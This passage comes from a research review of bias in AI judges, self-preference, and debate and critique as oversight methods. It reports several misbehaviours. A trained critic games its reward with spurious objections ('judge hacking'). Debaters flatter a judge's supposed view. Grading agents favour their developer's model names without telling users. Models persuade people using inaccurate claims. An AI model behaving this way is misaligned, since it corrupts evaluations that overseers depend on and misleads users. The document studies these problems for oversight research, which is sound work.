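| Votes for itself on those questions (deserved) | 76 | 30 |
| Questions where the judge's own answer is wrong | 20 | 60 |
| Votes for itself on those questions (undeserved) | 12 | 24 |
| All votes for itself | 88 | 54 |

The stronger judge votes for itself much more often than the weaker one, but 86% of those votes are deserved, compared with 56% of the weaker judge's. It also casts half as many undeserved votes for itself, so it does less damage overall. But it is worse at recognizing its own mistakes. When its own answer is wrong, it chooses that answer 60% of the time (12 out of 20), compared with 40% (24 out of 60) for the weaker judge.

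### Whether judges recognize their own writing

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked whether models favour their own writing because they recognize it. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 compare pairs of news summaries, one written by the judge and the other by a different model or a person. Summaries have no single right answer, but for each pair of models, the two judges' average preferences for their own summaries added up to more than 100%, so at least one judge in each pair must have favoured its own summaries too much.

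Without special training, GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from others with 73.5% accuracy. Training GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on examples from 500 articles raised their accuracy above 90%. The better a model became at recognizing its own summaries, the more it favoured them.

This suggests that recognition causes self-preference, but the training also made the models more confident in their comparisons, which could have strengthened an existing preference. A model could also favour its own summaries without recognizing them, because it writes the kind of summary it rates highest.

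Swapping the names attached to the summaries gave a more direct test. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favoured the summary with their own name on it, even though another model or a person had written it. Swapping the names made no clear difference on the other set or with Llama 2.

### When the judge got the question wrong

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used mathematics, general knowledge and coding questions to separate deserved votes from undeserved ones. Eleven judges from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of the same seven opponents. Models that answered more questions correctly were also more accurate judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. They also voted for themselves more often, and those votes were mostly deserved. In mathematics, the largest Qwen and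 Llama models deserved more than 95% of the votes they cast for themselves.

The same models did worse when they had answered incorrectly and the opponent was right. Qwen2.5-72B, the strongest of the judges, chose its own wrong answer 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on general knowledge. Across all the judges, this tendency generally increased with ability on both subjects. The Llama family was an exception in mathematics, where the smallest model chose its own wrong answer 33% of the time and the newest large model did so 34% of the time.

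The 86% figure is also less certain than it looks. It is an average across seven opponents, and Qwen chose its own wrong answer every time against five of them. Most of those five were weak models that would rarely have solved a problem Qwen could not, so there were few cases. Against GPT-4o, a stronger opponent, Qwen chose its own wrong answer 53% of the time.

In mathematics, writing out its reasoning before the verdict reduced Qwen2.5-7B's preference for its own wrong answers from 57% to 19%, and Llama 3.3 70B's from 34% to 21%. Versions of these models trained to reason at length showed slightly less of this preference, at 17% and 18%. But those versions had written their own answers and so were judging different ones, which means only the first comparison isolates the effect of reasoning.

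An AI judge might prefer its own mistakes without favouritism, just as an examiner who believes that whales are fish will mark "fish" as correct on anyone's paper, including their own. Prior beliefs also complicated the studies of people, and Chen and colleagues' design could not rule them out as an explanation.

### Substituting another model's mistake

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) developed a test for self-preference in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. When a judge had answered a question wrongly, they replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and had it judge again. If a judge gives its own wrong answer a 60% chance of being the better one, and another model's wrong answer a 55% chance, only the 5-percentage-point difference can be self-preference.

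The researchers repeated the experiments of four earlier studies in this way, including Panickssery's and Chen's. On average, 89.6% of the apparent self-preference also appeared when the wrong answer came from another model. On MATH500, the mathematics questions that Chen and colleagues had used, the eleven judges' preference for their own wrong answers averaged 39%, only 2 percentage points higher than their preference for other models' wrong answers.

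On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the average excess was by contrast 7 points, and the excess was statistically significant for seven of the eleven judges. The next table lists the Qwen and Llama judges from smallest to largest.

| Judge | Wrong answers tested | Preference for own wrong answer | Excess over another model's wrong answer (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 173 | 53.9% | 2.8 |
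| Qwen2.5 7B | 111 | 52.8% | 10.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70 | 60.0% | 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 66 | 67.6% | 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 50 | 62.0% | 19.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 210 | 18.7% | −12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 145 | 35.5% | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 109 | 46.8% | 7.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58 | 65.4% | 23.3 |

In both families the excess grows with model size, as it would if AI judges showed a sophistication effect. But larger models make fewer mistakes, probably on harder questions, so each row covers a different set of questions. A large model may also argue for its wrong answer better than the models that supplied the replacement answers. Roytburg and colleagues partly addressed this by using only replacements from models of similar accuracy and, in another check, only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were similar but less precise. If they hold, a judge's agreement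 with its own conclusion cannot explain the whole excess, and the way the answer is written must also matter.

On the news summaries, this method reversed the original finding. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favoured other models' inferior summaries over their own inferior ones by 18 to 23 points. However, GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, so the result depends on its judgments.

The benefit of reasoning also became less clear once the researchers subtracted each judge's preference for other models' mistakes. Reasoning before the verdict then reduced self-preference in some cases but increased it in the Qwen models. The improvement that Chen and colleagues found may have come mostly from judges getting better at spotting wrong answers, whoever wrote them.

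### Style and names

Hiding which model wrote an answer does little to reduce a judge's bias if the judge favours its style. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports a test on medical questions in which every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges ranked the same answer. Hiding the names removed only about 8% of the bias. The judges also favoured answers from other models in their own family about as much as they favoured their own.

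Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that self-preference disappeared when judges did not know whose work they were scoring. The task probably explains the difference, since their judges scored selections rather than written answers, which left little style to like or recognize. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, regardless of who had made it.

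Familiar wording does not seem to fully explain self-preference either. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), judges favoured their own code over other models' code even when both were among the code they found most predictable. Their self-preference was stronger for code they identified as their own.

### Whether reasoning protects against other biases

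AI judges have many biases unrelated to who wrote an answer. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) compared two reasoning models with similar models that do not reason at length: DeepSeek R1 with DeepSeek V3, and a reasoning version of Llama 3.3 70B with the original. The judges chose between answers that people had rated, and also answered factual questions with ten options.

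In one test, the prompt falsely stated that most people preferred the wrong answer. On the answers people had rated, the reasoning models lost less accuracy than their non-reasoning counterparts. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell by an average of 20.5 percentage points, compared with 32.5 for V3, and the reasoning version of Llama lost 27.8 points, compared with 36.5 for the original. But GPT-4o, which does not reason at length, lost only 7.3 points.

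On the factual questions, DeepSeek R1 kept its answers more often than V3 when the prompt cited a false majority or a false authority. But R1 had also answered more than 90% of the mathematics questions correctly without these cues, compared with 60% or less for V3, and a judge that has worked out the answer has good reason to keep it. The reasoning version of Llama was about as accurate as the original on the factual questions, and it changed its answers more often in seven of the eight comparisons. Reasoning seems to have helped judges resist the false cues mainly when it helped them find the right answer.

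The DeepSeek models also tended to favour whichever answer came second. On one set of questions, R1 was right 85% of the time when the better answer came second and 60% when it came first. Wang and colleagues suspected that the models treated the later answer as the conclusion of a train of thought. Inserting "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers made the models favour the second one even more. But V3's gap was larger than R1's, at 93% against 39%, so training in long reasoning is unlikely to be the main cause.

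Switching reasoning on and off in the same model is a cleaner way to measure its effect. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen3 4B, a small model, in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*. The table shows how often the model's verdict stayed the same when they changed something that should not affect it.

| What changed | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the answers | 83.4% | 91.3% |
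| Claim that most people prefer one answer | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| Claimed author (Qwen3, ChatGPT or a human expert) | 91.2% | 93.2% |
| Claimed gender, race or health status of the author | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| Irrelevant remark about the author | 89.2% | 93.8% |
| Length of the worse answer | 73.9% | 83.5% |

Reasoning made the judge more consistent in every test. It helped least in the claimed-author test, the one closest to self-preference, where consistency fell slightly on two of the four types of question. Part of the overall gain probably came from greater certainty, since a judge is less likely to change its verdict on questions it can answer. With reasoning, the model's accuracy on one group of questions rose from 77% to 96%.

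### Strong judges and the twelve-bias benchmark

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested LLM judges for twelve biases, including preferences for long, confident, flattering or neatly formatted answers. They started with pairs of answers that people had ranked and changed a superficial feature to favour the worse answer. To avoid counting ordinary mistakes as bias, they mainly measured the share of originally correct verdicts that became wrong after the change.

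| Judge | Original accuracy | Correct verdicts that became wrong | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.9% | 10.2% | 384 | 291 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 83.4% | 11.8% | 444 | 222 |
| Kimi K2 | 80.4% | 12.4% | 437 | 340 |
| Qwen3 8B | 75.8% | 22.2% | 766 | 303 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.1% | 35.2% | 1,087 | 118 |

The stronger judges were less biased, which is the opposite of the pattern for self-preference on MMLU. The last two columns suggest a larger difference than the main measure shows. The changes were designed to make the worse answer look better, so verdicts that switched from wrong to right probably mostly reflect random variation or reconsideration. Claude's verdicts switched from right to wrong 93 more times than from wrong to right, out of 4,504 verdicts, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's did so 969 more times.

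Zhou and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes judges less biased. But Kimi K2, which they do not count as a reasoning model, did about as well as DeepSeek R1, so general ability could explain much of the difference. Judges with similar accuracy can also differ in bias. Two judges built on the same small Llama model and trained to give each answer a single score were both about 83% accurate, but one changed 11.4% of its correct verdicts and the other 23.3%. The researchers attribute the advantage of judges like the first to larger and cleaner training data.

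These studies seem to disagree partly because they compare different things. Jayarao and colleagues measured the effect of reasoning within one model, while Zhou and colleagues compared models that also differ in size and training. Wang and colleagues found the largest effects on questions of taste, where a judge cannot check the answer. The studies also use different measures. A judge that always chose the longer answer would be perfectly consistent when someone inserted a false claim about majority opinion, even though it was badly biased.

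### A grading experiment with shuffled names

Names can influence a judge even when they are unrelated to the answers. After finding that some models favoured their own developer when advising users, Betley and colleagues tested whether this also happened in grading. They used Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4. Both are coding agents, which can open files and run programs.

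Each agent received a file of ten questions, with four different answers to each, and had to pick the best answer to each question. Claude Haiku 4.5 had written all the answers, but a column in the file attributed them to Claude Opus 3, Claude Haiku 3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The researchers assigned these names at random for every file, so an agent that ignored them would choose each name about 25% of the time. Each agent graded 2,500 everyday requests and 2,500 mathematical proofs.

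Both agents more often chose answers attributed to the two more capable models, Claude Opus 3 and GPT-4o. They also preferred answers attributed to their own developer's models, but less strongly. On the proofs, Claude Code chose answers labelled Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and answers labelled GPT-4o in 26%. It favoured Claude Opus 3 on the everyday requests too. Codex favoured GPT-4o on the everyday requests but chose answers with the two labels equally often on the proofs.

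The agents might have favored their own developer's model because they believed it was better. To check, the researchers asked the underlying models, without reasoning, how well they expected each named model to perform. For everyday requests, Claude Opus 4.7 rated Claude Opus 3 below GPT-4o, but Claude Code still chose Claude Opus 3 more often. GPT-5.4 rated Claude Opus 3 slightly above GPT-4o, but Codex chose GPT-4o more often. On the proofs, however, Claude's ratings matched its choices.

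A third agent, running Qwen3.6-Max, favoured answers attributed to Anthropic's models on both sets of questions, although none of the answers were attributed to a model from Qwen's own developer. Claude Code's preference for Anthropic's names may therefore come partly from the reputation of Anthropic's models in the text many models learn from. That would not explain why Codex favoured GPT-4o, but Codex did so on only one of the two sets.

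The researchers then gave the two main agents the everyday requests along with instructions to be fair. Telling them to load only the columns appropriate for a fair and objective assessment removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. A stricter instruction to load only the questions and answers removed it in both. Both instructions concern which data to open, so they probably worked by keeping the agents from seeing the names. The results do not show that an agent can disregard a name it has seen.

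In 1,500 grading runs across the three agents, no agent told the user that the names might have affected its choices. The researchers did not examine the agents' chains of thought in this experiment, so the agents may have mentioned the names there.

### Which of these biases are motivated

Motivated reasoning requires a favoured conclusion. A judge that prefers whichever answer comes second does not have one, because it switches to the other answer when the order is swapped. Preferences for long or neatly formatted answers, or for answers that follow the words "let me think", are also systematic errors rather than motivated reasoning. Chen and colleagues controlled for order by having each judge compare every pair twice, with the answers swapped, and recording a tie if it chose different answers.

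Claims about a majority or an expert push the judge towards a particular answer, but as with a user's opinion, deferring may be reasonable if the judge cannot check the answer. Choosing an answer because a more capable model supposedly wrote it is similar, since a model's reputation is some evidence of quality. However, the agents' task was to judge answers they could read for themselves.

Most of what earlier studies measured as self-preference also seems to be error, since judges accepted other models' wrong answers nearly as readily as their own. On MMLU, judges' greater acceptance of their own wrong answers more plausibly reflects motivated judgment, but it could also come from preferring a certain style of explanation rather than favouring their own side.

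The preference for a developer's name is the strongest candidate for motivated reasoning, because random assignment rules out differences in both quality and style. But the Qwen agent's choices show that a model can favour the name of a company that didn't develop it. To separate loyalty from the effect of a company's reputation, researchers could train otherwise identical judges to identify themselves as products of different companies, then check whether each judge favours the company it identifies with.

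Irving and colleagues proposed debates between two copies of the same model. In such a debate, a judge's preference for that model helps neither side, but a preference for longer or later answers can still decide the result. A judge's preference for a developer matters more when the judge compares that developer's systems with a competitor's or monitors them for misbehaviour.

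## Debate and critique experiments with human and AI judges

A biased judge may still reach the right verdict if a capable opposing debater points out what it has missed. Researchers have tested this with human and AI judges, and have begun to use debate in training.

### Early experiments with hidden information

The first clear successes came from debates about a text that the judge could not read, the set-up that Michael and colleagues used with human debaters. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges reach the right answer. Non-expert human judges were right up to 88% of the time. Optimizing both debaters for persuasiveness made judges more accurate.

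But debaters in such an experiment also supply facts. The honest debater can quote a passage that settles the question and that the judge could not have found alone. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with and without this advantage, using weaker models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant's side was assigned at random. Compared with a judge who answered alone, debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, but otherwise the results were mixed.

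Consultancy is a weak baseline for debate, because a consultant arguing for the wrong answer can leave a judge worse off than no help at all. It is harder for debate to help a judge who already believes something false, since the arguments then have to change that belief rather than supply missing information.

### People who start with a wrong belief

Carro and colleagues tested this with 507 people, about half of whom started with a false general belief. Each person judged one case about one of ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite claims in three short turns each, with no information about what the judge believed.

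| What the judges saw | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The improvement in the first row is unlikely to be chance, but part of it may have little to do with the arguments. Judges who start below 50% on a two-option question would improve on average if they switched answers at random, though random switching would not be expected to take them past 50%. The judges who saw a debate ended about 9 points more accurate than those who heard a consultant, but with about 100 people or fewer in each group, that gap could be chance. The second row suggests that judges may have applied what they learned to related questions, though 58.4% is not clearly better than guessing.

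Judges' confidence after the debate helped predict whether they were right. Across two of the conditions, 61% of all verdicts were correct, but the figure rose to 75% when the judge was at least 85% confident. Only 28% of verdicts were that confident, so an overseer who relied only on these would have to leave most questions undecided.

### What an opponent protects

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested judges on COVID-19, a subject on which people have strong opinions. They recruited 34 Americans with mainstream views and 34 sceptics to judge claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultants, and judges could question them between turns.

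| Judges' outlook | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate helped judges with mainstream views and sceptics equally, by about 7 percentage points. The researchers emphasize that its advantage over consultancy was larger for the mainstream judges, at 15.2 points compared with 4.7 for sceptics. This gap arose because consultants misled the mainstream judges.

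The experiment is also a weaker test of bias than it seems. Sceptics started out almost as accurate as everyone else, so their general beliefs about the pandemic had not made them much less accurate on these claims.

The opponent's contribution can also be calculated from the published figures. The next table compares debates with the consultancy sessions in which the consultant argued against the judge's first answer.

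| How the judge's answer changed | One-sided argument against it | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Of judges who started wrong, share who ended right | 75% | 45% |
| Of judges who started right, share who ended wrong | 51% | 15% |

Many judges changed their minds after hearing a one-sided case, whether or not it was true. Adding an opponent made judges much less likely to abandon a right answer. It also made them less likely to abandon a wrong one, because the opponent now defended it, but this effect was smaller, so debate helped overall.

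Judges who were confident and wrong were the hardest to correct. Among judges who began with a wrong answer, debate moved 62% of those with low confidence to the right answer, compared with 33% of those with high confidence. Consultants corrected 42% of the highly confident group, but the difference from debate could be due to chance. An able opponent therefore helped little where bias was strongest, although some of the judges' resistance may be reasonable.

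### AI judges

AI judges gained less consistently. Carro and colleagues showed the same kind of debate to five commercial models, first without interfering with their beliefs and then with a general belief planted in the system prompt. The planted belief was true for half the judges and false for the rest.

| Judge | Own beliefs: before | Own beliefs: after | Planted belief: before | Planted belief: after |
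|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 51.5% | 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 52.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 50.3% | 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 53.8% | 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 52.3% | 50.8% |

When the judges kept their own beliefs, only GPT-5.2's improvement was statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate, though that could be chance. These models probably knew most of the facts from their training, so they could learn little from a debate in which the honest debater had no hidden passage to quote. A dishonest debater could still talk a judge out of a right answer. Accuracy fell the most for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

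Debate clearly helped only GPT-5.2 when the models kept their own beliefs, but the results reversed when the researchers planted a belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o improved significantly, while GPT-5.2 hardly changed overall. Among the judges with a false planted belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 16.7% to 5.6%, the largest drop of any model.

Instruction-following could explain this result more simply than belief entrenchment in a capable model. The judges had instructions to answer authentically from the assigned point of view, but to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model that follows instructions closely might keep the assigned view longer. An instruction to hold a belief may therefore be a poor substitute for a belief produced by training.

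Rahman and colleagues had better results with planted beliefs. They gave GPT-4o the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants. After debates, the GPT-4o judges with these personas were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. Carro and colleagues suggest that the two studies may differ in how strongly the planted beliefs overrode what the models already knew.

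### Panels of judges

If judges have different biases, a panel might correct errors that remain after a debate. Carro and colleagues grouped their human judges' verdicts and counted votes. Under majority voting, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. These gains are only about three points larger than the gain for single judges, and they come from regrouping the same people's answers, not a new experiment.

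Discussing the case in small groups after the debate did not further improve people's accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% afterwards. Accuracy rose by about three points when people discussed the case with two AI models, but this could be due to chance.

The make-up of a panel of AI judges mattered more than its size. Panels of seven did no better than panels of three. Discussion lowered the accuracy of a panel of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 from 50.9% to 48.1%, though that drop could be due to chance. It raised the accuracy of panels of different models from 58.3% to 64.3%. The mixed panels also had more varied personas, so it is unclear whether the models or the personas made the difference.

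Copies of the same model tended to adopt the majority view. In panels of three that did not have to agree, judges in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When panels had to reach a consensus, the figures were 54% and 5%, and accuracy fell significantly.

In the panels of three copies, pressure to conform led judges away from the truth more often than towards it. Minority judges with a true planted belief gave up the right answer 26% of the time, while those with a false one adopted the right answer only 18% of the time. In mixed panels of three, the pattern reversed, at 19% and 26%, although the change was clear only in panels of seven. In *SLMJury*, small models that marked answers with the correct solution in front of them became less accurate after criticizing each other's verdicts, in every combination tested.

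### When one debater uses biased rhetoric

In these experiments, neither debater deliberately exploited the judge's weaknesses. Liu and colleagues tested debates in which one debater did, while keeping the evidence the same. They had language models argue about who was guilty in four detective stories with known solutions, with one debater accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They then rewrote only one debater's later speeches, in a style aimed at a known human bias. They did this equally often for each side, so the style gave neither the true nor the false accusation an overall advantage.

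Each participant judged one of 68 debates. Judges chose the debater with the altered speeches about 58% of the time, in line with the overall shift of 8.6 percentage points. Each of the four styles seemed to help by 7 to 11 points, but there were too few judges to establish the effect of any one style.

The judges were right only about 52% of the time on average, with 63% accuracy when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. The researchers attribute this gap to speaking order. But each story used only one order, so the gap could also exist because the culprit was easier to identify in two of the stories than in the other two.

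A minority of judges seemed to resist the rhetoric. After giving their verdicts, judges said whether they had noticed any bias and on which side. Among those who had seen altered speeches, 30% correctly named the side that used them. These judges had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Recognizing the rhetoric may have protected them, or judges who had just rejected a debater's case may have been more likely to call that debater biased.

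Judges who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on other considerations, such as motive. Those who cited physical evidence may have been more careful in general, so telling other judges to focus on it might not make them equally accurate.

The size of the effect is hard to generalize to other debates. The researchers kept only altered debates that had moved at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction, so the rhetoric was probably more effective than in an unselected sample. They also told the models which style to use, so the experiment does not show how often a debater would discover such a style in training. Only one debater in each debate used the style. If both used it equally well, the effects might cancel out, or the judge might have more rhetoric to see through.

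### When a critic helps

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models to write summaries and criticize them. When people could read a model's criticisms, they found about 50% more flaws, including flaws in summaries that other people had written to mislead them.

As the models grew, their summaries became harder to criticize, as one would expect if more capable writers hide their mistakes better. But larger models also became better critics and were generally better than smaller ones at finding faults in their own work, so their ability to criticize kept up with their ability to write. However, the researchers found no clear sign that the gap between a model's ability to recognize a flawed answer and its ability to explain the flaw was closing. A critic may therefore have relevant knowledge that never reaches the judge.

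In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal investigated when an AI judge benefits from a critic, using programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer and argued for it. A second copy of that model, the critic, agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In the comparison condition, the judge heard only the proposer. Unlike the usual consultant, this proposer always defended its own answer, which makes the comparison a fairer test of the critic's value.

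The researchers scored judges on a scale that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, because strong models are usually right and a judge that approved everything could therefore do well on plain accuracy. They also read the transcripts behind correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the problem itself.

| Debaters | Judge | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked: proposer alone | Judge checked: with critic |
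|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped the first three pairs. In each, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and once the critic had spoken, the judge checked less itself and treated the critic's opinion as testimony. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points but was still clear.

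Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong answers. In the three successful pairs, the critic reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. A second independent proposer did not have the same effect on the two programming pairs tested, so more computing power alone does not explain the benefit. The critic's first message produced all of the benefit, and later rebuttals changed almost no verdicts.

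The successful pairs had both a better critic and a judge that checks, and the others had neither, so the effects of the two can't be separated with only five pairs. The successful pairs were also the most capable, so general ability could explain part of the pattern. If so, ability made these judges more open to correction, contrary to the prediction that more capable reasoners resist it more.

In the successful pairs, the judge's score was almost identical to the critic's. The judge's verdict was therefore about as good as the critic's opinion, and any bias in the critic could pass directly to the judge.

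### Debate as a training method

Training puts more pressure on a judge than a single debate does. Kenton and colleagues trained a solver related to Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. They knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

| What supplied the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
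| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic raised peak accuracy by 2.1 points, which is 45% of the 4.7-point gap between training with the judge alone and training on the correct answers. The researchers consider it more important that accuracy then stayed near its peak with the critic but declined with the judge alone. On a task without known answers, nobody could tell when to stop training, so a method that keeps its gains is safer than one that reaches a similar accuracy only briefly.

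The same model played solver and critic. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's votes that it won, and the critic received the rest. In one version, the researchers told the critic to confirm correct solutions and object only to real flaws. It often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, because conceding earned it less reward. It eventually behaved just like a critic told to make the strongest possible case against the solution. Some of its objections identified real gaps in the reasoning, and others were quibbles about the wording of the problem.

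The reward thus gave the critic a directional goal, regardless of its instructions. Such a critic might recognize that a solution is right and object anyway, or it might reason its way to a flaw that isn't there. Only the second would be motivated reasoning, but both receive the same reward. The solver still improved, which suggests that training can work despite a biased critic when the judge can dismiss its weaker objections.

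That tolerance depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. The researchers think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training without a constraint like this. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

The solver's rewards also mattered more than its instructions. When the researchers told it to give wrong answers, it did so at first, then learned to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as before. This is encouraging, but the researchers did not test a preference from earlier training, which is harder to override than a prompt.

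They also weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. With this weaker judge, the solver's accuracy held up better when it could reply to the critic, nearly matching its accuracy with the normal judge and no reply. With the normal judge, a reply made no difference, just as rebuttals added almost nothing in the experiment by Elasky and colleagues. Extra rounds may be worth adding only when the judge cannot check the dispute for itself.

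In a further test, a critic learned to classify solutions correctly when the researchers rewarded it for doing so, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge was hard to sway or that its verdicts were too erratic to learn from. A critic can therefore recognize the correct verdict and still fail to convince the judge.

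### Persuasion without an opponent

People who judge AI systems may face more persuasive advocates than any they have met. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI models and people try to change British participants' views on policies in text conversations. The human persuaders included elite debaters, among them four world champions, who helped choose the topics, had paid time to prepare and could win up to £1,000. The AI models still moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than the elite debaters, and 8.2 points further than members of the public.

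The models' main advantage was how much they could write. They averaged 294 words per message and replied almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to reply. When the researchers limited a model to human message length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims.

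Participants were poor at noticing when claims were wrong. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no correlation with whether participants felt the other side had lied or made things up. An opponent who could point out errors might have helped, but these conversations had no opponent, which makes them closer to consultancy than to debate.

Models also persuaded people to act. In a separate experiment, each participant could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation on an unrelated subject, talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence. But among participants surveyed again after five to ten months, the models' effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, neither the model nor the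 fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

This experiment provides evidence about persuasive skill, not motivated reasoning. The researchers told the models which position to argue for, so the choice of side is not evidence of how a model reaches its own conclusions. A model can argue well for a case it knows is weak, or sincerely believe a slanted case and fail to persuade anyone. Slanted reasoning might also make a model's case more persuasive, but this experiment did not test that.

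Persuasive skill is also a poor measure of general ability. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) summarizes earlier research with nearly 77,000 British participants. Model size was not the main driver of persuasiveness in that research, and training could make very small models as persuasive as the largest commercial ones. A weak reasoner might therefore defend a wrong answer more convincingly than a strong reasoner would, because of how its developer trained it.

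### Debaters who share a bias

Most debate experiments do not account for what the debaters would have answered themselves. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) did so in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They asked four models moral dilemmas and other questions with no agreed answer, repeated and reworded the questions, and kept 145 on which every model gave consistent answers. The models then debated these questions with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge.

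When models could choose a side and the prompt described a judge who would probably disagree with them, they tended to be sycophantic, defending the judge's supposed view instead of their own. When they argued both sides in turn, they won more often with the view they had originally expressed. Yet when GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments by the same model, it rated the ones against that model's own view as better written on average, particularly in clarity and relevance.

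The researchers see the first of these results as support for debate, since it suggests that a debater is less convincing when it argues against its beliefs. But they point out that a debater that sincerely believes something false could defend its error as effectively as an honest opponent defends the truth. Another possible explanation for the result is that the judge agreed with the debaters' original views from the start, since language models often give similar answers to moral questions.

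Similar answers are a greater problem when both debaters are wrong. Suppose a solver gets 20 of 100 questions wrong, and a critic notices 70% of the errors. If the critic's own beliefs are unrelated to the solver's mistakes, 6 wrong answers go unchallenged. If the critic instead shares the false belief behind half of the errors, it never objects to those ten but still notices 70% of the other ten, so 13 wrong answers go unchallenged. The judge may also trust these answers more because a critic has approved them.

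In the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, the proposer and the critic were copies of the same model, and the critics' mistakes were mostly approvals of wrong answers rather than false objections to right ones. That could mean that the copies shared the same misconceptions, or that the remaining errors were hard for any model to spot. Testing a critic from a different developer with similar overall accuracy would help separate these explanations, because it should catch more of the errors if they come from shared misconceptions.

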